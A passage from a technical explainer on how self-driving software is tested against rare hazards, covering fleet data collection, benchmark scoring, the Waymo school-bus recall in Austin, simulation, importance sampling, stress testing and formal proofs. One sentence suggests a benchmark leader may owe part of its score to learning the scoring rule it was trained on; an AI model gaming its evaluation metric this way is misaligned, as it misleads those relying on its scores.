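The car can't upload everything it records. Eight 8-megapixel cameras taking ten images a second produce about 2.3 terabytes an hour before compression. The car keeps the last minute or so in temporary storage and saves it when a trigger fires. Useful triggers include hard braking, a disagreement between sensors or models, and a request for remote assistance. The carpet sets off the first two. If both sensors missed it and the car rolled over it gently, none of the three would fire. Triggers therefore work best for hazards that the software has at least partly detected, and engineers need some randomly saved clips to find the rest.

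After the upload, engineers search the archive for similar clips. A neural network can convert each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a search program finds the clips whose numbers are closest to those of the uploaded clip. Motional built a machine-learning tool, Omnitag, to replace manual searches. A search for the carpet might find 300 clips of carpets, mattresses and logs. But if the network gives dark carpet and dark asphalt similar embeddings, the search will mostly return clips of empty road.

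People then outline the object in each clip and mark what the car should have done. They set some encounters aside for testing and keep all the images from one encounter in the same set. Otherwise the network might be trained on one image of a carpet and tested on another taken a tenth of a second later.

During retraining, 300 clips among three million make up only 0.01% of the data, so engineers show them to the network more often. If they overdo this, the network may start to mistake dark patches for carpets.

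The last step is a regression test, which checks that nothing else has become worse. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same large set of cases and compare the results case by case. If the new version fixes 60 failures and causes 20 new ones, it has 40 fewer failures overall, but all 20 new failures might involve the same hazard.

Waymo released a regression of this kind in August 2025. Its cars already had a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the software could then wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. The new predictions may well have been better on average. A test could have found the fault only by running the complete software next to a stopped school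 bus and checking that the car stayed where it was.

### Running new software silently

A developer can also run new software alongside the active version on cars in service, a method known as shadow mode. The new software receives the same sensor data, but its commands do not reach the brakes or the steering. Engineers then compare the two sets of commands.

Silent running is a good way to find false positives. If the silent version commands 50 hard stops in 100,000 miles at places where the active version drove on without trouble, most were probably needless. Silent running could also have revealed the school-bus fault, because the active version would have kept the car still while the silent one commanded it to go. The recall report does not state whether Waymo tried this.

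Like a replay of recorded traffic, silent running can't show what would have happened if the car had followed the new commands. If the silent version commands braking half a second earlier for the carpet, the recording can't show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. On a ramp, the silent version may command a merge while the active one waits. Because the car stays on the ramp, the silent version repeats the command a tenth of a second later, and a hundred such commands may amount to a single decision. Comparing the two versions also misses every hazard that both overlook.

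### Public collections of rare events

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Waymo published for research on end-to-end driving. The dataset contains 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, from eight cameras. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, although that many clips would last more than 22 hours.

Waymo first used automatic rules to sort its recordings into 11 groups, such as construction, cut-ins and foreign object debris, which includes animals and flooded roads. For a group of hand-picked cases, it also used Google's AI model Gemini to search for particular objects. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

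That percentage makes the events seem rarer than they are. At 30 mph, a 20-second clip covers a sixth of a mile, so 0.03% of the miles is roughly one clip every 500 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter about 20 such events. Crashes with animals are thousands of times rarer. The rules also depend on labels from Waymo's existing perception software, so they can't find objects that the software failed to detect. On-ramp driving makes up only 1.7% of the collection, or about 70 clips, which is very little for studying merges.

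*nuReasoning* (2026) is larger, with 20,000 clips. An AI model scored each candidate from its description of the scene, and people checked only those that scored at least 5 out of 10. They accepted 81.72% of these, which is a measure of precision. Recall is unknown because nobody checked the lower-scoring candidates. About 81% of the accepted clips scored 5 or 6, which means the car had to adjust its driving but was not close to a collision. Only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10. Work zones make up a large share of the clips, so a good average result could hide poor results with animals.

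### How Waymo's collection scores a response

A recording contains only the path the car took, and several other paths may have been just as good. Waymo's raters therefore choose the moment when the hazard becomes visible and select three possible paths for the next five seconds. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a major fault, such as an unsafe or illegal manoeuvre or a late reaction, and 1 for a minor fault, such as needless braking. They can deduct more when faults occur together. At least one of the three must be acceptable, with a score of 6 or more.

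The software under test then proposes its own path. After three seconds, it can be up to 1 m to the side of a rated path and 4 m ahead of it or behind it without losing points. After five seconds, the limits are 1.8 m and 7.2 m. The limits shrink at speeds below 11 m/s (25 mph), to half these values near standstill. If r is the error divided by its limit, in whichever direction this ratio is larger, and s is the score of the rated path, the software gets

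s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

The scoring program uses the rated path that gives the best result, averages the scores at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4. Suppose that path has 10 points, and the software's path is 1.5 m to the side of it after three seconds and 2 m after five. The software gets 3.2 points at three seconds and 7.7 at five, for an average of about 5.5.

The next table lists five entries from the comparison by Xu and colleagues. CoVLA and nuScenes are collections of recorded driving, and CARLA is a driving simulator.

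| Software | Training data besides Waymo's collection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | CoVLA | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | nuPlan | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | None | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | CARLA, NAVSIM (filtered nuPlan data) and another Waymo collection | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | nuPlan and nuScenes | 7.556 |

Poutine had the best score when the paper appeared in October 2025. Its reinforcement learning used this same score as the reward, so part of its lead may come from learning the scoring rule. A much simpler program using three front cameras scored 7.543.

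The score is useful for comparing programs, but a developer can't use it as evidence that a car is safe enough. Under the raters' rule, a path with one safety fault and no other faults gets 8 points, and software that turns the wrong way still gets 4. A path one metre to the side of a perfect one gets full marks, even if a cyclist is riding in that metre. A score of 7.986 therefore doesn't mean that the software responds safely in 80% of cases.

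### Making rare events artificially

Even a large collection may contain only a few examples of a particular hazard, so developers also create synthetic ones. They can paste an object into a real recording or build the whole scene in a simulator. A newer method uses a generative world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to produce the sensor images that would follow from a given action. An engineer could use it to generate a deer on a snowy road and then vary the deer's position and the car's speed.

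Artificial examples can help a great deal even when they are unrealistic, as with the bumps that Li and colleagues added to the road in their lidar scans. In the table above, however, DiffusionLTF, which was trained partly on simulated driving, scored slightly lower than UniPlan, which has the same basic design but used no simulated driving. Their other training data also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of simulation.

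The main danger of artificial scenes is that the network learns from their flaws. If every generated deer has a slightly sharper outline than the background, the network may learn to detect deer by that outline and miss real ones. A world model can also get the physics wrong, for example by making a plank bend like cardboard when a tyre hits it, and a planner might learn that planks are harmless. The developer can check for such errors by training one version with the artificial data and one without, then testing both only on real events that were in neither training set.

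The developer also decides how often the artificial hazards appear in the training clips. If one clip in ten contains debris, the network may overestimate how likely debris is on a real road, so engineers have to set its braking threshold using data from ordinary driving.

Koopman expects generative AI to help with unusual combinations of familiar things, but thinks it will probably not be enough because it is statistical. A world model trained without any data on how kangaroos hop has little basis for predicting how one will move.

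### Estimating what is still unseen

A developer can't list the kinds of event that its cars have never met, but it can estimate how often they will occur. The Good-Turing rule does this by counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once. If there are N₁ of these among N recorded events,

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

If 400 of 10,000 recorded events are the only examples of their kinds, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 4%. This works because each of those 400 events would have been new to a fleet that had recorded all the others. The other 9,600 would not, since the fleet would already have recorded another event of the same kind.

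The rule gives the right answer for the invented example in the first section, and the developer can use it without knowing how many kinds of hazard there are. In that example, a car meets each of 10,000 kinds of hazard once per 100 million miles on average. After 10 million miles, the fleet will have recorded about 1,000 events, and about 905 kinds will have appeared once. The rule gives 90%, which matches the share of kinds missing from the data. After 100 million miles it gives 37%, which is also correct.

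Chance has only a small effect on the estimate when there are many events. If N₂ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly twice, the standard error is about √(N₁ + 2N₂)/N. With 400 kinds seen once and 150 seen twice, the 95% interval is about 3.5% to 4.5%.

The definition of a kind matters far more. The next table uses invented numbers for the same 10,000 events.

| What counts as one kind | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next event is new |
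|---|---|---|
| A broad group, such as debris or animals | 0 | 0% |
| A type of object and its movement, such as a ladder sliding across the lane | 400 | 4% |
| The same, with the light, weather, road and traffic | 6,500 | 65% |

A developer could choose broad groups and claim to have seen everything. Waymo's 11 groups would give 0%, although its collection contains many objects that appear only once. A more useful definition would put two events in the same kind if software trained on one can also handle the other. Engineers can test a proposed kind by training the software without one of its events and checking whether it still responds correctly to that event.

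The rule also assumes that future events will resemble past ones. It will underestimate the number of new kinds if the fleet moves to a city with different animals, or if many of the events came from one storm. Collections of selected clips are unsuitable because the selection changes how often each kind appears. The count also omits events that set off no trigger. The 4% is a share of events rather than harm, so the unseen kinds might account for most of the deaths.

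### School buses in Austin

School buses are common in American cities, yet Waymo struggled to correct how its cars behaved around them. Faulty software reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. In October, engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often and found the cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November.

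The school district in Austin, Texas, could check whether Waymo's update had worked because it had cameras on all 519 of its buses. On 20 November, it told Waymo about five more violations since the company announced the update on 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but the company did not agree. On 24 November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked Waymo in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it planned to stop driving at those times and whether it had an appropriate fix. The district had documented 19 incidents by then.

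In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, and the session lasted four hours. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described a joint effort to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, and claimed a material improvement since its software update. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed the session. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations. According to the headline of a March 2026 Wired article that Koopman cites, the attempt to help train the cars didn't work.

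The later violations don't prove that training on the new data failed, because Waymo may not have finished retraining and testing by then. The data may also have been the wrong kind. According to the recall report, the software gave too much weight to keeping out of the bus's way. Recordings of flashing lights in a parking lot do little to correct that, especially if no bus is trying to get past.

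A violation on 12 January had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. Better training on light patterns might have made the question unnecessary. The case also shows why engineers should check remote staff's answers before using them as training labels.

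The NTSB later added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said that every car had the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it.

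Human drivers in Austin pass stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year. Comparing that fairly with Waymo's 24 requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. Before the district installed its cameras, the number was 10,000 to 12,000 a year, and Hafezizadeh attributes the drop to fewer repeat offenders. A fine can change one driver's habits immediately, but a fault shared by Waymo's cars remains until engineers find a correction that works.

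### Is more data enough?

Supporters of collecting data on a large scale argue that a bigger fleet finds more kinds of event and more examples of each. The most frequent gaps usually show up first, so the early gains should be the largest. Waymo's researchers report gains from adding rare events. In a test by Xu and colleagues, training on the long-tail collection raised a model's score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras raised it by another 0.08, as much as the extra training had.

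They also report that data from other sources clearly helped the models built on large language models but made little difference to another group of models. The table only weakly supports this. HMVLM and AutoVLA use the same language model, and HMVLM scored higher although it trained only on Waymo's collection. They also differ in their training methods, so the result doesn't show that the extra data did harm.

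The disagreement depends largely on how fast failures decline as data grow. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels data on edge cases, told Tech Brew that traditional carmakers have learned that the required success rate is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. The article does not specify what the percentages measure, but going from 99.9% to 99.997% means removing 97% of the failures. If failures fall in proportion to the amount of data, this takes about 33 times as much data. If each tenfold increase in data only halves the failures, it takes more than 100,000 times as much. No fleet can grow that far, so engineers would have to choose the data much better or change the software.

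Koopman thinks data collection will not solve the problem in the foreseeable future because there are too many rare events, the world keeps changing, the number of combinations is practically infinite, and retraining on a known problem may fail. In his view, developers need to catch only enough cases to make the residual risk acceptable. He believes that even this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and that human remote assistants will have to handle the cases the software cannot. Ed Olson of May Mobility agrees that nobody can collect every case, but he hopes that software that can reason will handle unfamiliar ones. He points out that a 16-year-old with a new licence has seen very little and can still work out what to do in a strange situation.

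More data help with events that a fleet encounters often enough to record, label and test, despite Koopman's doubts about retraining. But a car also has to respond acceptably the first time it encounters a new kind of event, before anyone has data on it. Developers could provide evidence on this by publishing how many new kinds of event their cars encounter per million miles, using a fixed definition of a kind, and how often the cars respond safely to the first example.

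## Simulation, track tests and formal proof

A fleet may drive for years without recording a ladder falling from a truck while the next lane is full. Engineers can instead simulate the event thousands of times, stage it on a track, and prove how parts of the software will behave. All three methods start from an exact description of the event.

### From a falling ladder to a single test run

*Understanding Real-World Traffic Safety through RoadSafe365 Benchmark* (2026) describes a video in which a truck moves towards the right of its lane on a clear day and a ladder falls from it onto the road. Two cars behind it slow down and drive around the ladder, while the truck continues without stopping.

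A description in words, like this one, is called a functional scenario. Engineers turn it into a logical scenario by replacing the words with parameters and giving each one a range. Ideally they also add a distribution of how often each value occurs in real traffic. When they pick one value for every parameter, they have a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run. The next table gives an example for the ladder, with invented numbers.

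| Parameter | Range | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car and the truck | 15–30 m/s | 25 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Distance to the truck when the ladder falls | 20–80 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| Distance the ladder slides | 5–100 m | 80 m | 20 m |
| Braking that the road allows | 3–8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Height of the ladder above the road | 5–60 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Sideways position in the lane | −1.5 to 1.5 m | 0 m | 0 m |
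| Light | Night to full sun | Full sun | Full sun |
| Free space in the next lane | 0–100 m | 0 m | 0 m |

In both runs, the car needs 65 m to stop, including the distance it travels during a half-second delay. In run A, the ladder comes to rest 120 m ahead of where the car was when the ladder fell, so the car stops in time. In run B, the ladder slides only 20 m before catching in a joint in the road, and the car hits it at about 17 mph. A tester who varied only the car's speed would not learn how much the sliding distance matters.

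The ranges also have to exclude tests that no car could pass. If the ladder lands 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s and the lanes on both sides are full, we learn nothing about the software from a crash. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this error false rejection and find it in most methods that look for critical situations. In their example of the opposite error, false acceptance, a car drives straight through a green light, so nobody can tell whether it noticed the light. A test in which the ladder falls into the next lane has the same weakness.

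### Why a full grid is unaffordable

A seemingly thorough test of every combination of values would take 10⁸, or 100 million, runs with ten values for each of the eight parameters. Warner, Eddy and colleagues needed about 26 hours for 2,000 simulated runs of a truck, or 47 seconds each, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At that rate, all 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years or a thousand machines eight weeks, and engineers would have to repeat them for every new version of the software. Other scenarios have even more combinations. *Natural Adversaries* (2024), which tests driving software by rearranging ordinary roadside objects such as rubbish bins, counts 10¹⁰ possible placements.

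A coarser grid needs fewer runs but leaves gaps. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) used 11 values for each of three parameters, which gave 1,331 runs. The same detail for six parameters would have taken 1.8 million runs, so they cut some parameters to as few as three values and ran 19,800. Their grid had only four values for road grip, between ice and dry asphalt.

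Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs and found that most of them can pass a hard case but fail an easier one. Testing only the hardest cases to save runs could therefore miss failures. This happens because a program chooses between manoeuvres. It might brake correctly for a ladder 70 m ahead, but decide at 90 m that it has room to change lanes and then misjudge the gap.

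### Importance sampling

Random sampling, also called Monte Carlo simulation, draws each run from the distribution of real traffic. The share of runs that fail is then an estimate of the failure probability P. After N runs, the standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of P, is about

1/√(NP)

The runs have to produce about 100 failures to bring the relative standard error of the estimated failure probability, P, down to 10%. If P is one in a million per run, that takes about 100 million runs, as many as the grid requires.

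Importance sampling makes dangerous values more common in the test than on the road, then corrects for this in the calculation. Suppose that in 1% of real cases the truck is less than 20 m ahead when it loses its load, and that engineers raise this to 50% of the runs. Each of these runs then counts as only 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a run. The others count as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In general, if f(x) is how often a combination of values x occurs in real traffic and g(x) how often it occurs in the test, the estimate is

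P ≈ (1/N) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over all failed runs

Suppose the biased sampler makes one run in a hundred fail instead of one in a million. In the ideal case, every failed run has the same weight, 1/10,000. About 10,000 runs then produce 100 failures, and the estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/10,000)/10,000, or one in a million. The standard error is again about 10%, with a ten-thousandth as many runs.

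Real samplers don't reach this ideal, because engineers would have to know all the failures in advance to build an ideal one. Suppose half of the real risk comes from a type of failure that makes up only one in a hundred of the failures the sampler produces. Reaching the same accuracy then takes about 250,000 runs. With 10,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that this type never appears. If it doesn't appear, the estimate is about half the true value, but the calculated standard error is still about 10%.

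Repeating the whole estimate with new random numbers can expose this problem, because some repeats will include the missing type and give a much higher result. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) runs each experiment 50 times and measures reliability by the spread of the results. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error limit for a finite number of runs.

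Engineers can also refine the sampling with the cross-entropy method. They run a batch of simulations, shift the sampling towards the runs that came closest to failure, and repeat. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes using this method to estimate how often two aircraft come dangerously close. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes applying the same principle on real roads, by skewing a test drive towards conditions in which hazardous behaviour is more likely.

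### When the assumed traffic is wrong

The weights depend on f(x), so an error in the assumed traffic causes an error in the estimated failure rate. Suppose the car fails only if a truck is less than half a second ahead when it loses its load, perhaps because the truck has just cut in. The engineers assume that time gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. Gaps below half a second then occur in about 1 case in 11,000. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 seconds, they occur in 1 case in 740, and the real failure rate is 15 times the estimate. More runs reduce the standard error but can't reveal this mistake.

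Engineers also have the least data on rare values. A set of 1,000 recorded gaps would probably contain at most one below half a second, so the shape of the curve there is largely a guess. Parameters can also share a cause, as sensor misses can. For example, strong wind makes a truck more likely to lose its load and pushes the load sideways.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that importance sampling and similar methods typically require fully specified assumptions, detailed data or validated models. It examines which cautious claims a developer can still justify when the driving logs are too coarse for these methods. As a precaution, engineers can store the parameters of every run so that, if better traffic data arrive later, they can recalculate the weights without repeating the simulations, provided the test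 included the values that matter. They can also publish the failure rate under several plausible distributions instead of one.

### Searching for failures

Often a developer mainly wants to find failures and repair them, and can leave their probability for later. This allows much more aggressive searches.

The simplest search uses an engineer's knowledge of where danger is likely. In *VAST*, Ito and Azumi (2026) simulated a junction where buildings hide crossing traffic. When they placed the other vehicle at random on its approach road, 10 of 25 runs produced a dangerous encounter, defined by how closely in time the two vehicles passed. When they started it near the junction as the tested car arrived, 20 of 25 runs did. The average computing time per dangerous encounter fell from 260 to 110 seconds. Running and restarting the simulator took nearly all of that time, while choosing the scenarios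 took less than a tenth of a second.

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. At each moment of a run, the adversary disturbs the situation a little. It loses points for unlikely disturbances. If the run ends without a collision, it also loses points for every metre by which the vehicles missed each other. It therefore learns to cause collisions using disturbances that are as likely as possible.

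Warner and colleagues applied this method to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck made by Torc Robotics, which helped fund the work and employs three of the paper's nine authors. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the adversary added errors to that vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. The researchers also tried a second method, diffusion-based failure sampling. It starts with random errors, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, trains a generative network to produce more like them, and repeats the process.

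| Method | Runs in the final test | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Each of the two searches had 1,000 training runs before this test, so the table understates the effort they took. Neither the 94.6% nor the 0% shows whether the truck is safe. After 2,000 random runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.15%, at 95% confidence. Adaptive stress testing kept finding variations of a single pattern, which required errors much less likely than those behind the diffusion method's collisions. Warner and colleagues attribute five of the diffusion method's nine collisions to the planner and class the other four as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can.

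Warner and colleagues assumed random sensor errors with a standard deviation of 2 m along the road at a distance of 50 m. They chose this figure as an upper limit that a sensor would have to meet, and didn't measure the actual errors. Their model draws a new error at each moment, independently of the last, which makes a steady error extremely unlikely. But a real perception system can place a vehicle 2 m too far away for several seconds. The model also leaves out vehicles that the perception system misses altogether.

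Bayesian optimisation is useful when each run takes a lot of time or computing power. After a few initial runs, a statistical model predicts how dangerous each untested combination of parameters would be and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tests a combination with high predicted danger or high uncertainty, updates the model, and repeats. Awasthi and colleagues tested a planner that overtakes a slower car on a straight two-lane highway. Their grid of 1,331 runs, which varied three parameters, had revealed two groups of failures, one in which the car left the road and one in which the planner found no solution. Bayesian optimisation typically found both groups in fewer than 100 runs. With a greedier rule for choosing the next run, it missed one group within 150 runs in 5 of 10 attempts using one measure of danger and in 2 of 10 using another.

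The comparison with a full grid makes the method look better than it is. Failures made up 108 of the 1,331 grid points, so picking points at random would have found both groups of failures in about 37 runs on average. The program also stopped once it had found both groups, which was possible only because the full grid had already shown that there were two. Bayesian optimisation should have a real advantage when failures are rare and near misses help locate them, but this experiment doesn't test that.

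Language models can also write test scenarios. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used one model to invent layouts of obstacles and a second to criticise them, then fed the simulation results back to the first. They ran 512 generated scenarios 50 times each and did the same with random ones. The generated scenarios caused more failures and collisions but covered fewer kinds of layout, and some exceeded the limit of ten obstacles. The system under test was a simple simulated robot that moved among stationary obstacles in a round room, so the result is weak evidence about cars. Engineers also can't weight the failures to calculate a probability of failure, because nobody knows how often a language model would produce a given scenario.

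None of these searches can show that no failures remain. When a search finds no failures, the car may be safe, or the search may have missed the situations in which the car fails.

### How a simulator earns trust

A crash in simulation is a prediction about the real car. The simulator hardly needs to be realistic to reveal some errors. In one of Schäfer and Cichon's tests, the simulated locomotive drove past its intended stopping place on an empty track because nobody had programmed it to compare its position with its destination. But to predict whether a camera will detect a tyre tread at 120 m, the simulator has to model light and materials accurately.

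The most direct way to check the simulator is to repeat track runs in it with the same speeds, objects and weather. Engineers should record the simulator's prediction before each track run, or they may adjust the simulator to match the result. They then compare the simulated and real distance at first detection, start of braking and final position. Suppose the simulated car detects a tread at 135 m on average and the real one at 122 m, when the requirement is 120 m. Both pass, but the real car's margin is 2 m instead of 15 m.

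Matched simulation and track runs can't confirm a very small failure probability. If the two agree on pass or fail in each of 59 pairs, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that they agree in at least 95% of such cases. A simulator that is wrong in one case in a thousand would easily pass this check, yet its estimate of a one-in-a-million failure probability could still be worthless.

Engineers can simulate perception in two ways. They can render camera images and lidar points and feed them to the real perception software, which tests the whole chain but takes a lot of computing. Or they can skip the sensors and use a perception error model, which is much faster. It takes the true positions of all objects and returns what the software would probably report, including misses and false positives. The errors must depend on distance, the type of object and what hides it, and they must last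 for a realistic time. If the real software misses one ladder in ten in every image, a model that applies a 10% miss rate to each image separately will miss a ladder five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts.

Engineers have to fit an error model to real recordings, which rarely include debris such as ladders. They can also inject errors into simulations to learn which ones matter. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares 200 kinds of injected error, with about 50 simulated runs each, against 9,000 runs without them. Fifty runs are enough to find the worst kinds, but if a kind of error causes no collisions in 50 runs, its true collision rate could still be almost 6%.

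In simulation, Ito and Azumi gave the car data from roadside sensors at their blind junction, and collisions fell from 78% to 40% of runs. The simulator supplied exact positions without delay, so the benefit on a real road would probably be smaller.

Rendered signals are least reliable for some of the materials that matter most here:

| Material | Common simplification | What the real sensor may record |
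|---|---|---|
| Water | A shiny, flat surface | Reflected sky, moving spray and false lidar points below the road |
| Fur | A smooth body with a printed texture | A blurred outline and light scattered between the hairs |
| Dark rubber | One fixed reflectivity | Returns that change with dust, wetness and angle |
| Edges and glass | One thin laser ray with one return | A wide beam that hits two surfaces, or a return after several reflections |

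Small errors in these properties can change whether a car passes a test. If a tire tread reflects 5% of the light but the simulator assumes 10%, the simulated lidar detects it at 141 m when the true range is 100 m. The car then meets the 120 m requirement only in simulation.

A useful comparison between simulated and real images also has to include how the driving software responds to both, because images that look similar to people can affect the software differently. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) first used a standard formula to describe fog in their study of steering networks, *Testing Between the Test Cases*. The formula reproduced the fog images of the CARLA simulator reasonably well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, so they abandoned the formula.

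### Dummy deer and real ladders

Track tests use real sensors, tyres and brakes, so they include effects that nobody thought to simulate. The test team can easily obtain real debris, such as tyre treads and ladders. The team also needs soft copies for runs in which the car may hit the object, and a release mechanism that drops the load at the same point each time.

Animals are harder to copy. A dummy deer must have the right outline and moving legs for the camera, a suitable surface for lidar and radar, and warm skin if the car has a thermal camera. A foam deer that reflects too much radar would make the car look better than it is. The team can check the dummy by recording a live deer in an enclosure with the same sensors and comparing the signals. A cable or a moving platform then moves the dummy across the road. The dummy must start on time, because a car at 55 mph travels 2.5 m in a tenth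 of a second.

*Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles* (2021) describes tests of trucks with crash cushions that protect road workers, in which a driverless truck follows a human-driven one. The trucks drove 200 feet apart at 7.5 mph. After the first had passed, a technician used a rope to move a traffic barrel, and the team measured where the second truck detected the barrel and where the truck stopped. They ran each test three times, and even three successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 37%.

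A team that manages 50 approaches a day on a test track would need six days for the 299 faultless approaches that support a 99% detection rate, so it can test only a tiny part of what a simulator can. Awasthi and colleagues describe the usual division of labour, in which simulation finds the critical regions and track tests confirm them. The team should also repeat on the track some ordinary runs that the car passed in simulation, because repeating only the predicted failures will never reveal the dangers that the simulator misses.

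### Reachable sets and temporal logic

Unlike a test, which covers one run, a formal proof covers every run that fits a mathematical description. One way to do this is to calculate reachable sets, which contain all the positions a vehicle could occupy at each future moment.

Suppose a vehicle drives at 25 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After t seconds, while it is still moving, it must be between 25t − 4t² and 25t + t² metres from its starting point. This range is its reachable set, which runs from 34 to 54 m after two seconds and from 39 to 84 m after three. The self-driving car also has a reachable set, because its braking and speed measurement are inexact. If it brakes at between 4 and 8 m/s², it needs between 52 and 91 m to stop from 25 m/s, including the half-second delay. If its set never overlaps any other road user's, no collision is possible under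 these assumptions. The RSS distance for merging is a calculation of this kind for two cars in one lane.

The sets grow quickly, from 20 m long after two seconds to 45 m after three, so a planner that had to avoid them for ten seconds would hardly move in traffic. Instead, it can prove several times a second that its next short movement is safe and that it could still stop safely afterwards. For debris, the sets depend on assumptions about sliding and bouncing. A limit that holds for a ladder would be wrong for a loose wheel, which can roll for hundreds of metres.

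Engineers also need a precise language for requirements that extend over time, and many use temporal logic. It adds operators such as G (always), F (at some later time) and U (until) to ordinary logic. A requirement for the ladder might be

G(ladder in the lane within 120 m → F[0, 0.5 s] the car brakes or changes lane)

In words, whenever there is a ladder in the lane within 120 m, the car must begin to respond within half a second. The operator U fits several of the failures described in earlier sections. Once a car has stopped for a police officer's signal, it must stay still until the officer releases it, even if a bus hides the officer:

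G(stopped for the officer → (speed = 0 U officer gives permission))

A program can check such a formula against every simulated run and measure how narrowly the car met it, which gives the search methods a value to minimise. Scenic, the scenario language that Ito and Azumi use, supports temporal logic. A proof shows that a model of the car meets the formula in every possible run.

If the first formula said "ladder detected" instead of "ladder in the lane", a car that never detected ladders would satisfy it. But the car can't check the "ladder in the lane" version by itself, because only a simulator or a test team can supply the ladder's true position.

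### Bounds on a steering network

A neural network has too many possible inputs to test each one, but engineers can sometimes calculate limits on its output for a whole set of images. They do this with bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network instead of a single image.

A small example shows how engineers can calculate limits on a network's output. Let s be the strength of fog, from 0 to 1. A network has one neuron, h = max(0, 2s − 1), and its steering output is h − s. Since s and h both lie between 0 and 1, the output must lie between −1 and 1. These limits are correct but loose, since the true range is −0.5 to 0. If engineers split the range of s into four equal parts and calculate limits for each part separately, the combined limits tighten to −0.75 and 0.25. Testing only with no fog and full fog would miss the −0.5 output at s = 0.5, because the output is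 0 in both tests.

Ghalan and colleagues applied a more refined version to small networks that steer a simulated car by camera. They used two roads in CARLA, a highway loop and an urban main road. For each road they trained one network on clear weather alone and another on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. At 133 points along the main road, for example, they took a clear image and a foggy one from the same camera position and considered every blend of the two:

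image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s from 0 to 1

They split s into 16 parts and calculated how far the steering could drift from its clear-weather value. The lane was 3.5 m wide and the car 2.16 m, which left 67 cm on each side. At 20 mph, a constant steering error of about 0.84 degrees would take the car to the edge of the lane in 1.85 seconds. A network passed if its average drift over the whole route stayed below that angle for every choice of blends.

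Excluding clear weather, where the drift is zero by definition, there were 12 combinations of network, road and condition. Five passed both the calculation and simulated driving, and five failed both. In the other two, the network with mixed training drove the main road safely in fog and at night, but the proof failed. No single strength of fog or darkness broke the limit, but a strength that changed from point to point along the road did. Testing ten strengths at each of the 133 points would have required 10¹³³ combinations, while the calculation took a few minutes.

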